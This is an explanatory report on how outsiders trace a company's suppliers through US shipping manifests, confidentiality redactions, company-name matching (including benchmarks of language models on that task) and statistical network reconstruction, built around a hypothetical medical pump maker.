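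Britain publishes more than the United States about what a contractor has promised. Under the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, a public body in England must normally publish the details of a large enough contract within 30 days of signing it. If the contract is worth more than £5 million, the body must also publish a copy, normally within 90 days, though it may black out sensitive commercial information. If an English hospital group bought £8 million of pumps, an outsider could read how the maker had agreed to test them and compare that with what it later did. The American databases contain only a short description of each contract. Getting the text usually requires a Freedom of Information Act request, and Arkin reports that agencies have large backlogs of these.

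## What do shipping records show, and how do firms hide partners in them?

The pump maker's foreign suppliers barely appear in its own filings or in government contract databases, but some appear in the paperwork that shipping companies submit to American customs. If the pump maker moved its motor orders from an inspected plant to an uninspected one overseas, the new plant's name could appear in these records within a few weeks. The pump maker could, however, have the name removed by filling in an online form.

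### From a bill of lading to a searchable record

Suppose a plant in Vietnam sells the pump maker 9,000 kilograms of motors and sends them by sea to Savannah, Georgia. The carrier issues a bill of lading, which names the sender (the "shipper"), the receiver (the "consignee") and the goods. It then gives US Customs and Border Protection a manifest, which lists all the cargo on the ship and includes the data from each bill.

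Federal law has made parts of the manifest public since 1984. Under section 1431 of title 19 of the U.S. Code, the public can see the names and addresses of the importer and the shipper, the general character of the cargo, its weight, the ship and the ports. The government withholds a shipment's details if it finds that releasing them could cause injury or property damage, or if they are classified. Since 2024 it has also had to remove personal information such as passport numbers.

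The customs regulation, in eCFR's *Information on vessel manifests and summary statistical reports*, lists the 22 fields that Customs releases. Customs compiles the data daily and sells it at cost, officially on CD-ROM. The fields include a description of the goods, the container number and the "notify party", usually the company that the carrier tells when the cargo arrives. No field gives the price or the country where the goods were made. One field gives the foreign port of loading, but that port may not be in the country of manufacture if the seller routed the goods through a third country.

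Export records are less useful for finding customers, because the regulation forbids copying the consignee's name from an outgoing manifest. If the pump maker ships pumps to a hospital in Peru, an outsider can get the pump maker's name from the American record but would need Peru's own import records to identify the hospital.

Few people read the raw files. Companies such as Panjiva, owned by S&P, and ImportGenius buy them and sell searchable versions. Panjiva has more than a billion records from 17 countries, mostly in Latin America, though its data on Chinese exports to the United States end in March 2018. It groups different spellings of a company's name under one identifier. It also assigns each shipment a code from the Harmonized System, the international classification of traded goods. If the shipment's description contains a code, Panjiva uses that, and otherwise its software infers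 one from the text. One bill of lading may cover several products, so a single code can be misleading.

Panjiva's values are rougher still. For a minority of shipments, it estimates the value by multiplying the weight by the average price per kilogram in official trade statistics. If imported electric motors average $20 per kilogram, it would value the Vietnamese shipment at $180,000, but the true value would be $720,000 if the pump maker's precision motors cost $80 per kilogram. The estimate would also stay the same if the plant doubled its price.

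### How much trade the records cover

Economists at the Federal Reserve compared Panjiva's data with official statistics in *Bill of Lading Data in International Trade Research* (Flaaen, Haberkorn and colleagues, 2021). They found that the number of containers closely followed the official value of containerized imports from 2009 onward. The records for a given day are reasonably complete within two weeks, whereas official monthly figures take more than 30 days. The data therefore measure total sea trade well, but tracing one company's suppliers is harder.

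The American records cover only goods that arrive by sea, which made up nearly half of US imports by value in 2019. Ships carried 72 percent of imports from Japan and 64 percent of those from China, but only 9 percent of those from Mexico and 5 percent of those from Canada. The share of all imports arriving by sea may have fallen since. *The Manifest Modernization Act*, an article from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a Customs figure of 38 percent from May 2025. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but Flaaen and colleagues had already noticed air and land transport carrying a growing share of imports.

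The Federal Reserve economists focused their analysis on goods such as furniture because medical equipment and semiconductors are more likely to travel by air. An outsider might therefore find the pump maker's suppliers of heavy motors and plastic housings but miss the companies that send it chips and circuit boards.

Many sea records also lack names, so an outsider who finds the pump maker's shipments may still not learn who sent them. Flaaen and colleagues found that the shipper was missing from 20 to 35 percent of import records, depending on the year, and that the value was missing from more than 60 percent in every year. In a revised version, Flaaen and colleagues (2022) put the ranges at 20 to 36 percent for shippers and 10 to 37 percent for consignees. Since 2013 the shipper has been missing more often than the consignee. In 2021 the shipper was missing from 34 percent of records and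 the consignee from 19 percent.

A newer study by accounting professors Sandra Schafhäutle and Gurpal Sran finds a similar gap in about 100 million sea shipments from 2013 to 2023. About one in four had a redacted identity, and the share generally rose over time, according to a July 2026 article by Knowledge at Wharton. The abstract of an earlier version of their paper, *Redacted Identities in Shipment Records*, gave 16 percent for the same years. The revision suggests that the result depends on how researchers identify a redacted record, so one in four is best taken as approximate.

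The US Census Bureau's confidential database is more complete than bills of lading. It covers every mode of transport and includes shipment values, and companies cannot opt out. But researchers need the bureau's approval to use it, the data arrive almost two years late, and nobody may publish results about a named company. It also identifies foreign suppliers only by a short code made from parts of their names and addresses, whereas a bill of lading gives the full name.

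### How a partner disappears

An importer can ask Customs to remove its own and its suppliers' names and addresses from the public data, without having to show that disclosure would harm it. Each request lasts two years, and the importer can renew it indefinitely. International Trade Today reported that an online form introduced in 2020 cut processing time from 60–90 days to as little as 24 hours. Schafhäutle says the form takes about half an hour to fill in and that, as far as she and Sran know, nobody systematically monitors why importers use it.

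A confidentiality request covers only the names that the importer lists. If the importer lists "Acme Infusion Inc." and a carrier types "Acme Infusions", the shipment may still appear under the misspelled name. After importers complained that their names had become public despite their requests, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Improperly Formatted ACE Ocean Manifest Data Resulting in Release of Confidential Data* (2013) explained that carriers had been typing street addresses into the name field, so the names no longer matched. The few shipments that an outsider finds for a company that redacts its name may therefore be visible only because of clerical errors. If their number rises, the company may have a new carrier that makes more typing errors, rather than more imports.

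Importers often hire freight forwarders to book space on ships and handle the paperwork, and the record may also name the forwarder as the consignee in place of the buyer. In 2020, eight of the ten largest consignees were freight and logistics companies. The largest, Expeditors International, received 7 percent of all shipments. When Flaaen and colleagues removed the intermediaries they could identify, they lost about 22 percent of container volume. They checked only the 100 largest consignees and shippers by hand, so smaller forwarders probably remained in the data.

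If a forwarder receives the pump maker's motors, the notify party may still be the pump maker but may equally be a customs broker. An outsider who takes the record at face value would conclude that the Vietnamese plant sells motors to a freight company. If the pump maker switched forwarders but kept buying the same motors from the plant, the plant would seem to have found a new customer.

A search for the pump maker will also miss motors that arrive under a subsidiary's name or a trade name, unless the data vendor knows that the name belongs to the pump maker. Panjiva's link to S&P's financial database would help, but it existed for only 10 to 15 percent of the shippers and consignees in the American import data.

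Finally, a company can send its goods by air, truck or train. The public cannot see these manifests, partly because of an apparent drafting error. In July 1996 Congress extended the disclosure law to any "vessel or aircraft manifest". In October a technical corrections law replaced the words "such manifest" with "a vessel manifest", although the July law had already broken up that phrase. The U.S. Code now refers to a "vessel vessel or aircraft manifest". Panjiva and ImportGenius sued for access to aircraft manifests, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held in *Panjiva, Inc. v. United States Customs and Border Protection* (2020) that only ships' manifests are public.

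American sea records may hide a good deal of trade. According to Chinese customs figures reported by CSIS, Xinjiang sent $2.4 billion of goods to the United States in the first half of 2025. American law bars goods from Xinjiang on the presumption that they involve forced labor. Almost no shipments from the region appear in the sea records. CSIS suggests air freight as one explanation, which is plausible for pharmaceuticals. The records could also list a trading company elsewhere in China as the shipper.

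### Walmart's brief reappearances

Walmart imports enormous quantities of goods, but in Panjiva's data from 2007 to 2021 its monthly shipments are usually close to zero. They jump briefly in 2007 and 2012, and again in 2018. A reader unaware of confidentiality requests might conclude that Walmart had stopped importing for years at a time.

Flaaen and colleagues first suggested that all the jumps probably came from requests that had lapsed before Walmart renewed them. Their revised paper keeps that explanation for 2007 and 2012. In 2018, however, the new shipments appeared under the name "Walmart Inc. Bentonville", which Walmart had apparently not yet asked Customs to hide. Shipments under that name fell almost to zero in mid-2019, presumably after another request. Flaaen and colleagues inferred these explanations from the pattern because they did not have the requests, but the explanations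 are much more likely than Walmart's imports rising from almost nothing to thousands of shipments a month and then collapsing.

Suppose the pump maker's Vietnamese motors arrive every month until March and then disappear from the records. An outsider can check whether the trade stopped, because a confidentiality request removes only the names and addresses of the shipper, consignee and notify party. The ports, weight and description remain. If anonymous shipments of about 9,000 kilograms of electric motors start to arrive in Savannah from the same port in April, the pump maker has probably hidden its name. If the name comes back two years later, the request has probably lapsed. If there are no anonymous shipments, the pump maker may have dropped the supplier or switched to air freight. A few months without shipments would prove little, since most pairs of firms do not ship every month.

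If the pump maker hides only its own name, the records will still list the Vietnamese plant as the sender of motors to an unnamed buyer. An outsider who already knows the plant can therefore follow the trade through the plant's shipments. This is much harder if the outsider has never heard of the supplier.

Importers may be keenest to hide their new suppliers. Flaaen and colleagues warn that companies may redact new relationships more often, because competitors already know about the old ones. NYU Stern's *Supply Chain Secrecy*, which summarizes the earlier version of Schafhäutle and Sran's paper, reports that redactions are common in newer supply links. These redactions make drift harder to spot. If the pump maker's purchasing system chose an uninspected plant, an outsider would most need to see that plant's name, but importers often hide new suppliers' names for ordinary commercial reasons.

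Redaction is also too common to be much of a warning by itself. If a quarter of ordinary firms' shipments are redacted, the likelihood ratio is at most 4, by the same calculation as for unnamed customers.

### Who should be able to see the records?

In October 2022 an official advisory panel to Customs, made up of executives from 20 companies including Walmart, General Motors and Intel, proposed that the agency make all ship manifests confidential. The panel said it wanted to protect business information from data breaches. The Associated Press obtained and reported the proposal (Goodman 2022, *Walmart and Intel execs just advised the government to make shipping manifests*).

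The data-breach argument is weak, because manifest data are released lawfully and a company can already ask to have its name kept out. Importers can argue more convincingly that the rules are inconsistent. In *Make Your Manifest Data Confidential (If You Want)* (Forgue, 2022), a customs lawyer points out that air, truck and rail manifests are already confidential and that there is no obvious reason to treat ships differently. He adds that many importers do not know that their records are public and are unhappy to find out. In his view, confidentiality would not stop Customs from enforcing the law, because Customs can always see the full manifests.

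People who investigate forced labor reply that Customs often does not notice a problem until outsiders point it out. CSIS gives the example of wigs made by Uyghur forced laborers. Customs had shipping records that listed the address of a notorious internment camp, but it let dozens of shipments through before researchers and journalists found the records. Reporters also used manifests to trace $400 million worth of bicycles, made by Vietnamese workers in debt bondage in Taiwan, to buyers in the United States and Canada. Because these are cases in which tracing goods through shipping records worked, they don't show how often it fails.

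The proposal quickly met opposition from Senator Marco Rubio, who promised to fight it, and from 24 members of the House of Representatives, who urged Customs to reject it in a letter published by Rep. Doggett's office (2022). In the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Open Letter to CBP on Trade Data Transparency*, labor and human rights groups asked the agency to release air, road and rail manifests as well. The panel dropped its proposal on November 28, after discussions with Customs.

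The Manifest Modernization Act, first introduced in Congress in 2023 and since reintroduced, would do most of what the groups asked. It would make the same information public for air, truck and rail cargo as for sea cargo. Opponents say this would expose trade secrets and burden companies. CSIS answers that carriers and exporters already submit the information, and that importers could still ask for confidentiality. Confidentiality is a good answer to the worry about trade secrets, but it also limits what the bill could achieve. CSIS says that under the bill "all imports would be transparent", yet a company could still remove its name from the public record with the same form it uses now. The regulation in force in August 2026 still covered only ships.

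Greater scrutiny may lead companies to hide more. Schafhäutle and Sran studied cotton and clothing shipments from China around 2020, when an Australian research institute linked Chinese factories to the forced transfer of Uyghur workers. The share of redacted shipments rose after the institute's report and the import restrictions that followed. Importers that had bought heavily from China were more likely than others to have their names disappear from the records. The effect was weaker for importers with many visible shipments, who had less to gain from hiding. Schafhäutle and Sran stress that they did not observe forced labor and that their results do not show that importers knowingly concealed it. In anonymous interviews, however, importers said they used confidentiality to manage risks to their reputation.

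### What Customs may collect next

Customs may soon know much more about importers' suppliers. On June 3, 2026, President Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security to require more disclosure about supply chains (Executive Order 14411, "Strengthening Customs Enforcement"). In September, U.S. Customs and Border Protection published *Heightened Import Disclosures for Supply Chain Visibility* (2026), an early notice with 64 questions for the public to answer before the agency drafts any rules. Comments should be due on December 1, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's summary, *CBP Considers Deeper Supply Chain Disclosures; Comments Due December 1, 2026*.

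One idea is to collect the documents that foreign exporters give their own customs authorities, such as export declarations and invoices. If the Vietnamese plant declared $720,000 of motors on departure and the pump maker declared $400,000 on arrival, Customs would see the mismatch. The agency also asks whether importers should have to name the intended final recipient of the goods when that is not the consignee, which could identify the buyer behind a freight forwarder.

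The notice also shows that Customs can't rely much on its current data. Importers now identify a manufacturer by a code built from a name and address, and these may be the shipper's rather than the manufacturer's. Two companies can have the same code, and a company's code can change when it moves. Since 2022, Customs has been testing private identifiers as a possible replacement, including the Legal Entity Identifier and one issued by Altana.

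All of this information would go to Customs, and the notice includes no proposal to publish it. The agency asks whether importers have concerns about confidentiality, which suggests that it expects objections even to private collection. It also asks whether manifests should include the manufacturer's code. Adding the code would not necessarily make it public, because the law's list of public information includes the shipper but not the manufacturer.

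## How do errors in matching company names distort the map?

The Vietnamese plant that makes the pump maker's motors might appear as "Song Hong Precision Motors Co., Ltd." on one bill of lading and as "SONGHONG PRECISION MOTOR COMPANY LIMITED" on the next. An outsider has to decide whether both names refer to the same company. Treating one company as two adds a nonexistent supplier to the map, while merging two companies into one leaves a real supplier out.

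Researchers call the matching of company names entity resolution. They clean the names, choose which pairs of records to compare, score each pair, and treat two records as the same company if their score is above a cut-off.

### From two spellings to one company

Cleaning usually means putting names in the same case, removing punctuation and extra spaces, and ignoring legal forms such as "Ltd." and "Inc." The two spellings above become "song hong precision motors" and "songhong precision motor". Ignoring legal forms can remove useful information, since "Song Hong Ltd." and "Song Hong JSC" (a joint-stock company) may be separate companies.

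The next step is to rule out most pairs of names, because there are too many to compare them all. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (Gupta, 2026) covers 114,230 recipients of US federal contracts, which make 6.5 billion pairs. Comparing only companies whose names share a distinctive word cut that to 1.5 million. A pair that shares no such word is never scored, so better scoring cannot recover the match. The two Song Hong spellings share only the word "precision", which an analyst may treat as too common to count. Grouping names by short runs of letters would catch them, but in Gupta's data that method produced six times as many pairs as the shared-word method.

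For scoring, the classic method comes from a 1969 paper by Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, "A Theory for Record Linkage". It compares the records field by field. For each field, m is the probability that two records of the same company agree, and u is the probability that records of two different companies agree. The score S is a sum over the fields:

S = Σₖ wₖ, where wₖ = log₂(mₖ ÷ uₖ) if field k agrees, and log₂((1 − mₖ) ÷ (1 − uₖ)) if it does not

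Suppose the analyst treats names as agreeing when no more than two single-character edits separate them. The Song Hong spellings pass, because deleting a space and an "s" turns one into the other. The city also agrees, but one bill gives the address of the factory and the other gives the head office. With invented but plausible values of m and u, the calculation is:

| Field | Result | m | u | Weight |
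|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | agrees | 0.9 | 0.01 | +6.5 |
| City | agrees | 0.9 | 0.1 | +3.2 |
| Street address | differs | 0.6 | 0.01 | −1.3 |
| Total | | | | +8.4 |

The score is the base-2 logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so each point doubles the odds of a match. A score of 8.4 means that this pattern is about 330 times more common among true matches than among other pairs. If one candidate pair in a hundred is a true match, the probability that the two records refer to the same plant is about 77 percent. Adding the scores for each field assumes that the fields are independent, which is not quite right, because companies on the same street are always in the same city.

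Fellegi and Sunter used two cut-offs for how closely a pair of records matches. The analyst links pairs above the upper cut-off, rejects pairs below the lower one, and examines the rest by hand. If the upper cut-off is too low, the map shows different companies as one. If the lower cut-off is too high, it shows one company as two.

### Why a shared number is rarely available

An identification number would settle most of these cases. If both records had a Vietnamese registration number and the numbers differed, the probability of a match in the example would fall from 77 percent to about 6 percent. If the numbers agreed, the match would be almost certain. This assumes that the numbers agree for 98 percent of true matches and for one in 10,000 other pairs.

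Several systems assign ID numbers to companies, but each covers a different group. The US government assigns a Unique Entity Identifier (UEI) to companies that register to do business with it, and contract records give the UEI of both the contractor and its parent. The SEC assigns a Central Index Key (CIK) to everyone who files with it. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) works across borders but is meant for parties to financial transactions, so a small manufacturer may never need one. Many countries also number the companies in their national registers. In France, the nine-digit SIREN identifies a legal entity, and the 14-digit SIRET identifies one of its sites.

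An outsider who joins filings, contracts and shipping records will therefore rarely find the same company number in all three. The pump maker has a CIK in its filings and a UEI in its contract records, but the public fields of a ship manifest contain no company number. The Vietnamese plant probably has neither a CIK nor a UEI. Data vendors add their own numbers, but few of the shippers and consignees that Flaaen and colleagues studied had the number that links to S&P's company data.

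Records often lack a company's identification number even when they have a field for it. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, report that 73.9 percent of winning suppliers in a database of French public contracts had a valid SIRET. In Czech and Bulgarian contract notices from 2014 to 2017, only about a third of winner entries had a national number.

### How often matching goes wrong

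Researchers measure matching accuracy by precision and recall. Precision is the share of a method's matches that are correct, and false merges lower it. Recall is the share of true matches that the method finds, and splits lower it.

The largest recent test is *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026). OpenSanctions combines sanctions lists, company registers and similar sources, and its analysts decide which entries refer to the same person or company. The researchers compared OpenSanctions' rule-based software with several language models on samples of these decisions. The software found nearly every true match, but about one in six of its matches was wrong, because OpenSanctions had set a low cut-off and relied on analysts to remove the errors. GPT-4o, the best of the language models, found about 99 percent of the true matches, and about 99 percent of its matches were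 correct.

An outsider mapping suppliers should not expect a score of 99 percent. Companies and other organizations made up only 23 percent of the test pairs, and a third of the pairs were automatic matches, which raised every method's score. True matches also made up 77 percent of the test. GPT-4o wrongly accepted about 4 percent of the non-matching pairs. With the same error rates, its precision would be only about 72 percent on a list with ten non-matching pairs for each true match.

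Azqueta-Gavaldon and Ramos Cosgrove (2025), in *Beyond Traditional Algorithms*, tested ways of matching company names for Spain's central bank, whose staff use official registers to check the foreign companies that banks report. The test had 65 Portuguese cases, and the published percentages imply that only five of the scored cases were matches that should have been rejected. A method that counts single-character edits wrongly accepted two of the five, and Microsoft's Copilot accepted four. Copilot's overall accuracy of 93.65 percent is therefore a poor measure of how well it avoids false merges.

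Han and colleagues tested language models on a harder task, closer to the one an outsider faces with shipping records. They used 2,572 supplier records from French contracts, each with only a name, city and postcode, and chose companies whose names were easy to confuse. The models received the records one at a time and had to assign each to an existing company or create a new one.

| Study | Test | Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
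|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Sanctions and register entries | Rule-based software | 84.5 | 99.4 |
| Smith and colleagues | Sanctions and register entries | GPT-4o | 98.8 | 99.1 |
| Azqueta-Gavaldon and Ramos Cosgrove | Portuguese companies | Edit counting | 96.5 | 94.8 |
| Azqueta-Gavaldon and Ramos Cosgrove | Portuguese companies | Qwen2.5 | 96.6 | 98.3 |
| Han and colleagues | French suppliers with similar names | Qwen3-32B | 66 | 44 |
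| Han and colleagues | French suppliers with similar names | Mistral-24B | 90 | 2 |

The French results come from models that were given all or most of the records already matched to each company. These results are much worse than the others, mainly because the records contained little information and the names were very similar. When the researchers chose a cut-off using records whose correct matches they already knew, recall rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1 for five of the six models, with no detectable loss of precision.

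### One supplier split in two

If the matching software treats the two Song Hong spellings as different companies, the pump maker seems to have found a new motor supplier. If the old spelling then stops appearing, the pump maker also seems to have dropped a supplier, even though the only change was in how someone typed the name.

Suppose each of the pump maker's 200 suppliers has a 3 percent chance per year of appearing under a name or address so different that the software treats it as a new company. The map would then show an average of six false arrivals a year (200 × 0.03) and up to six false departures. The 3 percent is an assumption, and an outsider would have to estimate the true rate by checking a sample of arrivals by hand. The number of false arrivals would also vary by chance, usually between 2 and 11, so a jump from three one year to nine the next would not be surprising.

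False arrivals may also come in clusters. If a freight forwarder starts using a new template, or a data vendor updates its matching software, dozens of suppliers might appear under new names in the same month. To someone watching for drift, it would look as if the pump maker had suddenly replaced its suppliers.

Matching errors weaken the evidence even when they are equally common in all firms. Suppose an ordinary pump maker adds five suppliers a year and a drifting one adds ten. If errors add six false arrivals to each count, an outsider sees 11 and 16, and the ratio between the firms falls from 2 to less than 1.5. Lapsed confidentiality requests add more false arrivals even if the matching is perfect. Duplicate subawards make a link look larger than it is but don't add a partner.

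Most splits leave clues. If the new name first appears in the month the old one stops, with the same weight of motors from the same port, it is probably the same plant.

### Two suppliers merged into one

The opposite error, merging two companies into one, is harder to notice. Suppose the pump maker's purchasing system starts buying from an uninspected plant called Song Hong Motor Technology, in the same city as the inspected one. If the software merges the two, the outsider sees rising shipments from the old supplier and no new supplier. Anyone who wanted to hide a new supplier could deliberately choose such a name.

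Language models may be especially prone to this error with well-documented suppliers, such as one with ten years of shipments. Han and colleagues gave models either one or 16 verified records of a company, followed by a record from a different company with a similar name, and asked whether the last record belonged to the first company. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly accepted it 4.5 percent of the time with one verified record and 36.8 percent of the time with 16. The error rate rose by 24 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 22 for Claude Haiku 5.5, both newer models. The effect did not appear in the Czech and Bulgarian records, which included full street addresses.

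One false merge also makes others more likely. When Han and colleagues replaced one of four verified records with a record from the wrong company, Qwen2.5-32B accepted another record from that wrong company 55 percent of the time, up from 31 percent. Other software has a similar problem if it treats A and C as a match whenever both match B, because a single mistake then joins two whole groups of records.

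When tracking changes in a firm's counterparties, wrongly merging two companies is usually worse than splitting one into two, because a merge can hide a change entirely, while a split raises a false alarm that can be investigated. It therefore makes sense to set a high similarity cut-off for matching names and accept some false new counterparties, as long as someone has time to check them.

### A new name, a merger or a new owner

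Some changes in the records reflect real events but don't necessarily mean that the firm has changed partners. If the plant renames itself Red River Drives, it is still the same legal entity. Azqueta-Gavaldon and Ramos Cosgrove note that a company's code should stay the same after a change of name or legal form. An outsider can often confirm the change in a national register that lists former names.

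A merger ends at least one legal entity. If two of the pump maker's plastics suppliers merge, the map loses a point, even though the same factories may go on making the same parts. If one of them instead merges into a company the pump maker has never dealt with, the map shows one supplier leaving and another arriving, which is legally accurate, although the pump maker did not choose the new supplier.

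A company's name and numbers may stay the same when its owner changes. The rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne kept its name after the defense company L3Harris bought it. Gupta tested how well software could link subsidiaries to parents whose names shared no distinctive word with theirs, and every method found less than 5 percent of the links. The outsider has to look up the owner elsewhere, for example in Exhibit 21, the list of subsidiaries attached to a 10-K. Exhibit 21 confirmed 64.2 percent of the links of this kind that Gupta checked, and it can omit subsidiaries that are not material.

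The government's record of companies' parents is not always reliable. Gupta compared two official copies of the same registration data for 248 companies and found that they named a substantially different parent in 18.5 percent of cases. Some companies had changed owners between the two copies, some had not yet updated their registration after a sale, and some entries were wrong. One moving company appeared as the parent of 103 waste-management businesses.

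Some researchers map whole corporate groups instead of separate companies. *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models* (Köse, Diem and colleagues, 2026) grouped companies that share a website, which reduced 1,469 company records in S&P's data to 493. Three Sony companies, for example, became one. This prevents a group's subsidiaries from looking like separate partners. But the map would not change if the pump maker moved its orders from an inspected plant to an uninspected one in the same group.

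## Can missing links be inferred from partial data?

Even if an outsider matched every name correctly, the map of the pump maker's suppliers would still omit some, such as the chip company and any plant whose name the pump maker had hidden. Network reconstruction means estimating the links missing from the records.

Predicting whether two firms trade is a separate task from estimating how much money passes between them. Most researchers concentrate on predicting links, but the reasoning behind both tasks is easier to see in estimating amounts.

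### Estimating values from totals

Suppose two factories, A and B, make all the electric motors that a fan maker and a wheelchair maker buy. The accounts show that A sold $60 million of motors and B sold $40 million. They also show that the fan maker spent $70 million on motors and the wheelchair maker spent $30 million. No public record shows who bought from whom.

These totals fit any sale from A to the fan maker between $30 million and $60 million, and that amount determines the other three. If it was $60 million, B sold the fan maker the other $10 million and the wheelchair maker $30 million. If it was $30 million, the wheelchair maker bought all its motors from A. Far more is undetermined in larger networks, since 100 sellers and 100 buyers have 10,000 possible payments between them but only 199 independent totals.

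The maximum-entropy method chooses the table of payments that assumes the least beyond the known totals. Entropy measures how evenly the money is spread:

S = −Σᵢⱼ Ωᵢⱼ ln Ωᵢⱼ

Here Ωᵢⱼ is again the amount that buyer j pays to seller i. A table in which A sells only to the fan maker has low entropy, and an analyst who chose it would be claiming to know about a preference that the accounts do not show. The analyst instead looks for the highest entropy among the tables that match the totals. Calculus with one multiplier for each total (λᵢ for sellers, μⱼ for buyers) gives

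ln Ωᵢⱼ = −1 − λᵢ − μⱼ

Each payment is therefore a factor that depends only on the seller times a factor that depends only on the buyer. Only one table of this kind matches the totals, and Mungo and colleagues give its formula:

Ωᵢⱼ = sᵢ × sⱼ ÷ T

Here sᵢ is the seller's total sales, sⱼ is the buyer's total spending and T is all the trade in the network. The formula divides each seller's sales among the buyers in proportion to their spending. For A and the fan maker, it gives 60 × 70 ÷ 100, or $42 million.

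Suppose that A in fact sold only to the fan maker:

| Seller and buyer | Estimate ($ million) | True value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| A to fan maker | 42 | 60 |
| A to wheelchair maker | 18 | 0 |
| B to fan maker | 28 | 10 |
| B to wheelchair maker | 12 | 30 |

The estimates include an $18 million link that does not exist and put B's sales to the wheelchair maker at less than half the true amount. Checking them against the accounts would not reveal the mistake, because they match all four totals exactly. Reliable information that A does not supply the wheelchair maker would reveal it, and the other three values would then have to be $60 million, $10 million and $30 million to match the totals.

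Totals can set upper and lower limits on what one firm sold another. B cannot have sold anyone more than $40 million, and A must have sold the fan maker at least $30 million, because the wheelchair maker could have bought at most $30 million of A's motors. In a whole economy, even the largest firms make up a small share of trade, so the minimum for practically every pair is zero, and totals alone almost never prove that two particular firms deal with each other.

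### Estimating which links exist

The formula for values gives every seller some sales to every buyer. Real firms have dozens of suppliers, not millions, so a realistic reconstruction requires first estimating which links exist.

The maximum-entropy argument applies to whole networks as well as to payments. Suppose the analyst knew how many customers each seller has and how many suppliers each buyer has. The analyst would assign a probability to every possible network, choosing the highest-entropy probabilities that reproduce those counts on average. The counts are sums over links, so the logarithm of a network's probability is also a sum with one term for each link. The links are therefore independent, and the odds of any link are a factor for the seller times a factor for the buyer.

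In practice outsiders do not know how many partners each firm has. They do often know its size, and bigger firms usually have more partners. Researchers therefore replace the unknown factors with the firms' sizes and a single constant, z, which makes the odds z sᵢ sⱼ. Turning odds into a probability gives

pᵢⱼ = z sᵢ sⱼ ÷ (1 + z sᵢ sⱼ)

The analyst sets z so that the expected number of links in the whole network equals the actual number. If z sᵢ sⱼ is 0.05 for a pair of firms, the probability of a link is 4.8 percent, and doubling the seller's size raises it to 9.1 percent. For two very large firms with z sᵢ sⱼ of 50, the probability is 98 percent.

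If the outsider knows that three of the four possible motor links exist but not which three, z is about 0.0014 with amounts in millions of dollars. The probability of a link is then 86 percent for A and the fan maker, 80 percent for B and the fan maker, 72 percent for A and the wheelchair maker, and 63 percent for B and the wheelchair maker. B and the wheelchair maker do $30 million of business, but the formula ranks them below A and the wheelchair maker, which do not trade, because B is the smaller factory and the wheelchair maker is the smaller buyer.

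Size also cannot distinguish a motor factory from a bakery. Devetak and Mandel (2026), in *Industry Aware Firm Level Network Reconstruction*, point out that a large forestry company and a large carmaker would get a high probability of trading, although their industries rarely do. Ialongo and co-authors addressed this problem in 2022 by replacing the buyer's total spending with its spending on the seller's industry:

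pᵢⱼ = z sᵢ sₐⱼ ÷ (1 + z sᵢ sₐⱼ)

Here a is the industry of seller i, and sₐⱼ is what buyer j spends on that industry's products. If the pump maker spends nothing on baked goods, the probability that it buys from any bakery is zero. In a test on payments between customers of two Dutch banks, this version gave firms roughly the right number of partners and clearly improved the estimated values. However, according to Mungo and colleagues' review, the test did not include a standard score for comparison with other methods.

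Ialongo and co-authors could see each firm's spending by industry in the bank data, but the pump maker's annual report does not give this breakdown. Devetak and Mandel therefore use input-output tables, which almost every country publishes and which show how much each industry buys from every other. They multiply the odds of a link by the flow between the two firms' industries. An outsider could do this for the pump maker, but the result would describe an average company in its industry. The outsider could also set the probability to 1 for any link already found in filings or shipping records and use the formula only for the rest.

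### Learning from networks that are already known

Another approach is to train software on a known network to predict which pairs of firms trade. The analyst makes a table with a row for each pair, containing facts about the two firms and a 1 if they trade or a 0 if they don't. The software learns to predict the 1 or 0 from the facts.

In *Reconstructing production networks using machine learning*, Mungo, Lafond and colleagues (2023) inferred missing links with gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The inputs were the firms' sales, their industries and the distance between them. They used three datasets: 915 American listed companies from Compustat, 6,714 companies worldwide from FactSet, and 10,000 firms from Ecuador's tax records. Industry, location and size mattered most, and the method beat three simpler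 benchmarks.

The software's AUROC scores were about 0.91 to 0.95 on data from the same source as its training data. AUROC is the probability that the software ranks a randomly chosen real link above a randomly chosen pair of firms that do not trade. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

Scores like these depend on having a similar network to learn from, and no complete map of the American network exists. A model trained on American and Chinese companies in FactSet and tested on Japanese ones still scored above 0.75, meaning that it ranked a real link above a false one more than three times in four. Training on FactSet and testing on Ecuadorian data, or the reverse, lowered performance much further, though it was still better than guessing. FactSet mostly covers large firms in rich countries, while the Ecuadorian data also include small firms. The pump maker's biggest partners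 resemble the companies in FactSet, but a small molding shop that makes its plastic housings probably does not.

The software does better when it also has data on part of the network around each firm. One study of three carmakers' suppliers used measures such as the overlap between the products one company makes and those another buys, and scored around 0.8. A later version used a neural network that learned its own patterns from the known links, and scored about 0.95. It is hard to explain why such a network predicts a particular link, which is a drawback for someone who has to justify an accusation.

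A high AUROC still leaves an outsider with many false links, because far more pairs of companies do not trade than do. Researchers usually train on a balanced sample, discarding most of the pairs that do not trade, because a model trained on all pairs could be right about most of them by predicting that none trade. Testing on a balanced sample as well overstates the share of predicted links that are real. Suppose a model finds 90 percent of real links and wrongly accepts 10 percent of the others, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.95 implies. If it is tested on the pump maker's 200 real suppliers and 200 companies that do not supply it, it accepts 180 real suppliers and 20 false ones, so 90 percent of the links it predicts are correct.

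If the analyst instead tests it on 50,000 companies that might conceivably supply the pump maker, the model still finds 180 of the 200 suppliers. But it also wrongly accepts 4,980 other companies, so only 3.5 percent of its predicted suppliers are real. AUROC is the same in both tests, while the F-score, which combines precision and recall, falls from 0.90 to 0.07. Three Japanese studies that Mungo and colleagues review reported F-scores between 0.80 and 0.85, all with one false pair for each real link. Those scores are useful for comparing methods, but an investigator cannot take them as the share of predicted suppliers that would prove real.

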